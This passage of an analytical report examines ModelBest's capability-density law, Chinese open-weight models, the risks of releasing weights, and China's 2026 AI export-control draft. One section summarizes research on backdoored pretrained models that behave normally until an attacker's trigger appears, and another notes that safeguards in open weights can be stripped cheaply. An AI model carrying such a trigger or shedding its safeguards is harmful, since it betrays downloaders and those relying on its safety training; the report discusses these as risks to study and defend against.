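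Xiao and colleagues concede that the law's rate depends on the tests and reference models, and that some developers tune their models to the tests, which inflates the scores. They attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training text. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Higher density makes a model cheaper to run, but somebody still has to pay for the longer training. Users also can't count on getting a denser model by compressing a large open one. Of the compressed models that the group examined, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original.

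*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) raises a more serious difficulty. It tested 100 open models on recall of facts and separated the effect of size from that of release date. If the density law held for facts, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper overstates this result by calling it a falsification, because Xiao and colleagues fitted their law to other tests, and the paper itself accepts that density has grown for reasoning. But the result does limit where the law applies. The 6.5-billion-parameter model in the table may match its predecessor of a year earlier in reasoning, but it will probably recall far fewer facts.

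ModelBest's founders often call their measure "knowledge density" in Chinese, which is misleading if factual knowledge is the part that hasn't become denser. A device can look facts up if it has a connection, but otherwise it needs a store of documents. The robot guide that ModelBest built with the company Leju already answers visitors' questions offline from a local knowledge base.

The density argument also supports small models better than it supports open ones. To illustrate falling costs, Xiao and colleagues cite the price of a million tokens at the level of GPT-3.5, which fell from 20 dollars in December 2022 to 7.5 cents in August 2024. The cheap model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is closed. They do argue that openness speeds up the trend. On one knowledge test, density grew 50 per cent faster after the release of ChatGPT, which they attribute to more investment and to more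 good open models on which researchers could experiment cheaply. Both causes are plausible, but they arrived together, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

### The forecast for devices

In July 2026 Liu said models running on devices would need one to two years, or two to three, to match that year's Claude or GPT-5.6. He did not specify a device or tests, so it will be hard to tell whether he was right.

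The sizes of the closed models are secret, but a rough calculation can start from Kimi K3, the largest open model of that summer, with 2.8 trillion parameters. On the published trend, matching its scores would take 260 billion parameters after one year, 24 billion after two and 2.2 billion after three. A powerful laptop could hold the 24-billion-parameter model, and a phone could hold the 2.2-billion-parameter one. Liu's later dates are therefore in line with his own law, while one year looks too short, though this calculation extends the trend far beyond the models it was based on. Better chips would help only a little. Xiao and colleagues estimate that adding hardware progress shortens the doubling time from 3.3 months (about 100 days) to 88 days.

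In their August letter, the founders predict that the density law will hold for a long time. According to the text in 智东西, the trend is accelerating because models now help improve models. The founders give no figure for the acceleration. The two published doubling times, 3.3 months and then 3.5, show no acceleration, but both predate 2026.

Some abilities will arrive before others. ModelBest's phone model of December 2026 already solves olympiad problems at gold-medal level when given extra computation, while the knowledge results suggest that broad factual recall will come last. Even if the forecast is fully correct, people's phones will match what the leading companies offered one to three years earlier.

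### What ModelBest gains

Liu is arguing for a policy that benefits his company, ModelBest. His co-founder, Guoyang Zeng, openly acknowledged this to Beijing Youth Daily in August 2026. The newspaper reported that ModelBest both contributes to open source and profits from it, and that OpenBMB serves as the company's "talent reservoir". Zeng said the community's academic reputation was a large part of why people joined.

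Openness also attracts partners. ModelBest makes only models, and Liu wants other companies to build the hardware around them. He compared Apple, which does everything itself, with Android, which many manufacturers share. A company with a Steve Jobs could choose Apple's approach, he said, but "we haven't found our Jobs yet". Manufacturers that try a free MiniCPM model may then pay ModelBest to fit it to their products.

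The founders' letter describes the work of compressing a model, saving power and matching software to chips as a moat that competitors will struggle to cross. ModelBest therefore loses less by giving away the weights than a company that sells access to a model on its own servers would.

ModelBest raised more than 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and its July investors included state funds and carmakers. Liu's remarks about faith appeared eight days after the July round closed and 20 days before the company began preparing its stock listing. In August 智东西 reported that ModelBest's models would be in several hundred thousand cars that year. This commercial interest doesn't make Liu's reasons wrong, and his group was already publishing its weights in 2020, two years before the company existed. But it is a reason to ask for evidence when he argues from conviction, especially for the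 claim that the whole field needs what benefits ModelBest.

### Chinese open models and the "darkest hour"

By 2026 Liu's modest account of China's position was out of date, at least for open models. On 27 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, along with a technical report and three of its training methods. A week later Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and then opened it as well. State television celebrated these releases in *焦点访谈｜开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (央视网, 2026), which also reported that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on the largest model-sharing platform, more than American models. In November Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily called the largest open model in the world.

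A Hugging Face report, summarized in 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), found that in most months of 2026 the largest new Chinese open model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest American one usually had fewer than 130 billion. By Liu's own measure, size is not much to boast about. Use by others is better evidence. Hugging Face found in *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* that by mid-2025 developers had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen, compared with 27,000 on Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek.

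More than 80 per cent of the Chinese models above 20 billion parameters had fairly permissive licences. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, the summer's two very large models, were exceptions. Both came with revenue-sharing terms, according to 钛媒体, so under the strict definition they are less open than the newest MiniCPM models.

The founders' letter instead attributes China's advantage to having the world's most complete manufacturing system and its largest market for devices. It predicts that devices will become AI's main battleground because together they have more than ten times the computing power of the cloud. That total is less useful than it sounds, because it is spread over many separate machines and no single model can use all of it. The manufacturing argument is stronger, because a company adapting its models to cars and robots benefits from being near the people who build those machines.

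Despite this success, Wang asked in autumn 2026 whether open models were in their darkest hour. DeepTech gives four reasons for his pessimism: too many new models compete for attention, safety risks make developers hesitate to release, closed companies are using lower costs to take over the most attractive part of the market, and the models have become too heavy for ordinary developers. Wang now works for Inferact, which has a commercial interest in the last problem because it makes open models easier to run.

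Small models address only one of the complaints, which is how much hardware open models need. Wang recalled that in 2022 an image model could run on a GTX 1080 gaming card, whereas a leading open language model now needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre processors. MiniCPM5-2B does not need such hardware.

The crowding affects small models at least as much as large ones, because they are cheaper to train and more groups can make them. Wang says Qwen is popular because, researchers told him, it adapts well to new tasks, and because so many people use it that instructions for getting good results are easy to find. Someone who switches to another model has to work these out alone. MiniCPM therefore has to be clearly better than a small Qwen model to win people over.

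How strongly cheap closed models compete with open ones depends on where the model runs. For an office assistant with a good connection, a closed service may well be better value. But a car in a tunnel can lose its connection to that service, and Zeng said that drivers will not wait five seconds for a window to open. Running the model locally solves both problems, but closed models can also run locally, as Apple's own small models already do on its phones. Open weights also let users inspect the model, change it and keep it if the supplier disappears.

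Wang's advice was to stop chasing rankings and work out how to make money. Notes on a conversation with him in the newsletter aiproem list several ways for open-weight companies to do so: selling tokens, selling access to base models, training models further for customers, and making models run faster. Selling tokens is a weak prospect when customers run the model themselves, but further training and faster models are close to what ModelBest provides to carmakers. The notes also give a political reason for openness, as a check on the power of a few closed laboratories. Small models can provide that check only partly while the most capable models remain on other companies' servers.

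Developers of a model with 2 billion parameters have less reason to hesitate over safety than developers of Kimi K3, because the smaller model can do less. If Liu's forecast is right, this difference is temporary, because within about three years phones will be able to run models with the abilities that now worry developers of the largest ones.

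## What Liu and OpenBMB have said about the risks of open weights (2021 to 2026)

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. A search in Chinese and English found no public statement by Liu, ModelBest or OpenBMB about this, or about which capabilities would lead them to keep a model's weights private. The lack of a statement does not show that they are indifferent to the risk or have decided to accept it. They have written about other risks, beginning with a danger to people who download models.

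### Hidden backdoors

Most people who use an open model adapt it to their own task. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021), Zhengyan Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that this exposes them to sabotage. An attacker who publishes a tampered model can keep some control over the versions other people make from it, even without knowing what tasks those versions will be used for. An adapted model behaves normally until its input contains a signal the attacker chose, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants. The group demonstrated this with language and image models. Of the defences they tried, removing some of the network's units looked promising.

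The paper dates from the year OpenBMB released its first toolkit, so Liu's group was thinking about the safety of shared weights early on. However, it discusses downloaders as the victims. Getting weights from a trustworthy publisher protects people from backdoors but doesn't stop a downloader who means harm.

Backdoors have become more relevant to OpenBMB as its models have spread. OpenBMB's page for MiniCPM5-1B links to its own versions for Apple computers and popular local programs, and to versions from FlagOS, a software project that BAAI helped start, for nine kinds of chip. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with these files, but each is another file that users have to trust. OpenBMB also has to trust other companies' files, since it built MiniCPM-V 4.6 on weights from Alibaba and Google.

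### What OpenBMB tells its users

OpenBMB's 2024 licence banned eleven harmful uses. OpenBMB has since replaced it with the Apache licence, which has no such bans, and now only advises users. In a section on "Limitations and Responsible Use", it warns that MiniCPM5-1B "may produce inaccurate, biased, or unsafe outputs" and tells people to check the outputs before relying on them in high-stakes settings. It makes users responsible for evaluating the outputs, adding safeguards and obeying the law. OpenBMB published the notice against jailbreaking with MiniCPM5-2B in September 2026.

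This is reasonable advice for a hospital or a carmaker, which has its own reasons to add safeguards, but someone who wants the unsafe outputs will ignore it.

The same page describes how well MiniCPM5-1B uses tools, writes code and reasons, but its text includes no test of how the model responds to harmful requests. It lists reliability, following instructions and user experience as aims of the final training, but doesn't mention safety. OpenBMB may well run safety tests that it does not publish, and this page covers only one of its many models. Still, a company deciding whether to put MiniCPM5-1B into a product would have to do its own safety testing.

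### AI that builds AI

In June 2026 Liu joined a panel at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing on whether AI systems can improve themselves. According to 华夏时报's *AI制造AI？* (2026), he said that the intelligence revolution would reach its height when AI made AI, as the industrial revolution had when machines made machines.

Two other panellists were more cautious about whether it would work. An Bo of Nanyang Technological University said that self-improvement in a closed environment rarely succeeds while the AI is still weak, and Zhu Jun of Tsinghua argued that the process needs new information from outside. There is also a safety concern, because people may find it harder to check a system that other systems built. The newspaper gives each speaker only a sentence or two, so it is unclear from its summary whether Liu or anyone else raised this.

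### The case against release, and Tang Jie's reply

Critics argue that nobody can recall, patch or switch off an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, as The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* puts it. Anyone with the weights and a modest budget can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. Publishing a very capable model therefore gives it to everyone, including people who plan cyberattacks or want to build biological weapons. Companies with closed models make mistakes too, but they can correct them for all users at once and can cut off a customer.

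Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which develops the GLM models, took the opposite view in an internal memo that Bloomberg saw in July 2026. He wrote that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. The idea is that many independent people find flaws faster than a small, closed team. The Next Web notes that Tang has a commercial interest in this view, since Zhipu has spread abroad because its models are free. Liu's public case rests instead on faster progress and wider access.

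Supporters of openness also cite a letter in which 100 cybersecurity experts objected when the US government restricted a frontier model. They said the restriction hurt defenders more than attackers, who would get capable models anyway. That is a good argument for letting many people use a model, but a weaker one for publishing the weights, because a company can give thousands of security researchers access through its own servers.

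A version of Tang's argument reached Chinese state media in October. In *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, attacked what it called the American assumption that AI is safe only in a few hands. It argued that testing a leading model for safety takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed to train one.

Testers outside Zhipu have produced useful results. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports two evaluations of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that GLM-5.3 was the best at cyber tasks of the open-weight models it had tested, and about four months behind the most advanced American models. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3 410 attempts at exploiting software flaws in a sealed test environment. The model succeeded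 in 50 of them, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had at first given only to selected organizations. Zhipu said that the model's cyber abilities had grown faster than expected late in training.

So outsiders who examine a model can discover abilities that may surprise even its developer. But if they discover them after the weights are public, the developer can only warn people and change the next version. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. Whatever Zhipu's reasons, a gap like that lets outsiders test a model while the developer can still decide to withhold the weights. This would give Tang most of the scrutiny he wants and meet part of the critics' objection, although two weeks is a short time for such testing.

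### Models of one to eight billion parameters

Both sides of this dispute focus on leading models. There are no known misuse tests of MiniCPM, so any claim about how far the arguments apply to OpenBMB's small models is an inference.

The point about recall applies fully to small models, and in practice probably more than to large ones. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. That limits who can misuse them, whereas MiniCPM runs on a phone.

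The harm from open weights depends on what the models can do, and small models are still well behind the leading ones. Tasks that take broad specialist knowledge should stay difficult for them longest, because factual recall per parameter has not improved the way reasoning has. But cruder harms don't require a leading model. A small one can write thousands of fraudulent messages cheaply, with no provider to notice. Other small open models can do the same, so OpenBMB would prevent little of this harm by withholding its own.

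Tang's argument also applies only partly to small models. They are the easiest to examine, since a student with one graphics card can test MiniCPM5-2B, but someone has to choose to do it. A government laboratory and a leading competitor examined GLM-5.3 because it was close to the frontier, and a model for phones may never get that attention. Fixes also arrive slowly, because a corrected model helps only those who install it, and a car or robot may run an old copy for years.

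If capability density keeps doubling every 3.5 months, small models will not stay this limited. A model with 8 billion parameters would match Kimi K3's test scores around the start of 2029, about two and a half years after K3's release. That date is only a rough guide, because the estimate of the doubling rate didn't include any cyber tests.

By then, though, defenders will have had those years to prepare. A model that can find the software flaws of 2026 is much less dangerous in 2029 if programmers have already used the frontier models of 2026 to find and fix those flaws. This delay is the best argument for the safety of small open models, and it differs from Tang's argument. It works for software, which people can repair, but less well for fraud, where the weakness is human trust, or for biological weapons, where defences take much longer to build. It also depends on developers testing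 their small models for dangerous abilities before each release.

### Beijing weighs openness against control

China's government took up the same question in 2026. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers of regulation for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would undergo a security review. The state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or limit them to domestic use. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the proposal. MiniCPM would most likely fall in the lowest tier.

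On 8 July Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the talks, that China's commerce ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Two of those people said the limits might cover open models as well as closed ones, but perhaps only future releases. Officials were worried about Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself. In the South China Morning Post the same day, Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, as saying that as open models came to pose similar cyber and biological risks, China might decide they were too dangerous to release.

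Xi Jinping spoke on 17 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the event at which Liu called open source a faith. Xi said China must encourage open source. His second point was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster argues that many people overlooked this second point and heard only a promise that the releases would continue. He thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and hadn't yet decided how to balance them. He adds that the government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not find those risks unacceptable.

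Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the hardware is expensive and because anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor what users post. Only the second reason holds for a model that fits on a phone.

### The October draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to an existing export-control catalogue (商务部, 2026). A spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control (*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026). The banned exports would include AI that generates and alters malicious code. Exporters of AI that helps to find software flaws would need a licence.

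A large model needs a licence if it meets any one of three thresholds, which the magazine 南风窗 (South Wind Window) lists in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). MiniCPM is far below all three.

| Measure | Threshold in the draft | MiniCPM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 2 trillion | 35 billion in MiniCPM-V 4.7 |
| Training computation | 10²⁶ operations | about 4 × 10²³ for MiniCPM4 |
| Ability | among the world's top ten | well outside, unless small models have a ranking of their own |

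The computation figure uses the common estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. MiniCPM4 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²³ operations, less than half a per cent of the threshold.

The draft also has rules that apply to models of any size. Yuyuan Tantian explains that developers could not export a model trained on what the state classes as "core data", and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data". No public information suggests that MiniCPM used either. The rules could later affect a company that adapts models for cars and robots, if its customers' data falls into either class.

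The thresholds for AI agents are closer to OpenBMB's work. According to 南风窗, the draft would restrict agent technology that handles at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90 per cent of the time and has the same success rate when combining several. Another threshold concerns systems in which 60 or more agents work together. OpenBMB has published ToolBench for tool use and AgentVerse for multi-agent work, though there is no evidence that they reach these levels.

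China's draft export controls, as they stand, would almost certainly not affect MiniCPM. The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Future open releases would receive automatic licences, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The controls on models also exclude "lightweight on-device deployment", according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). ModelBest would have more to consider if it sold unpublished technology abroad or came under foreign control. 南风窗 traces the new rules partly to Meta's attempted purchase of the Chinese-founded agent company Manus, which Beijing blocked in April.

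Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register the technology, its purpose, the expected price, the recipient and the country. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) called this an "approval", which is an overstatement, because the interim rule requires companies to provide information but not to get permission. The rule does give the government advance notice of what companies plan to release.

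The public could comment until 15 November, and registration continues until the revised catalogue takes effect. The final version was still pending in late October, when the latest of these reports appeared, so the thresholds may change.

The catalogue's criteria may have to change if Liu is right about capability density. At the published rate, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters would be as capable in October 2029 as a 2-trillion-parameter model from October 2026. A limit on parameters would miss such a small model, and so would a top-ten ranking once more capable models had come out. Its release would also count as on-device deployment, which gives every user a copy of the weights and is the hardest kind to reverse. The ministry has said that it will adjust the catalogue as the technology develops.
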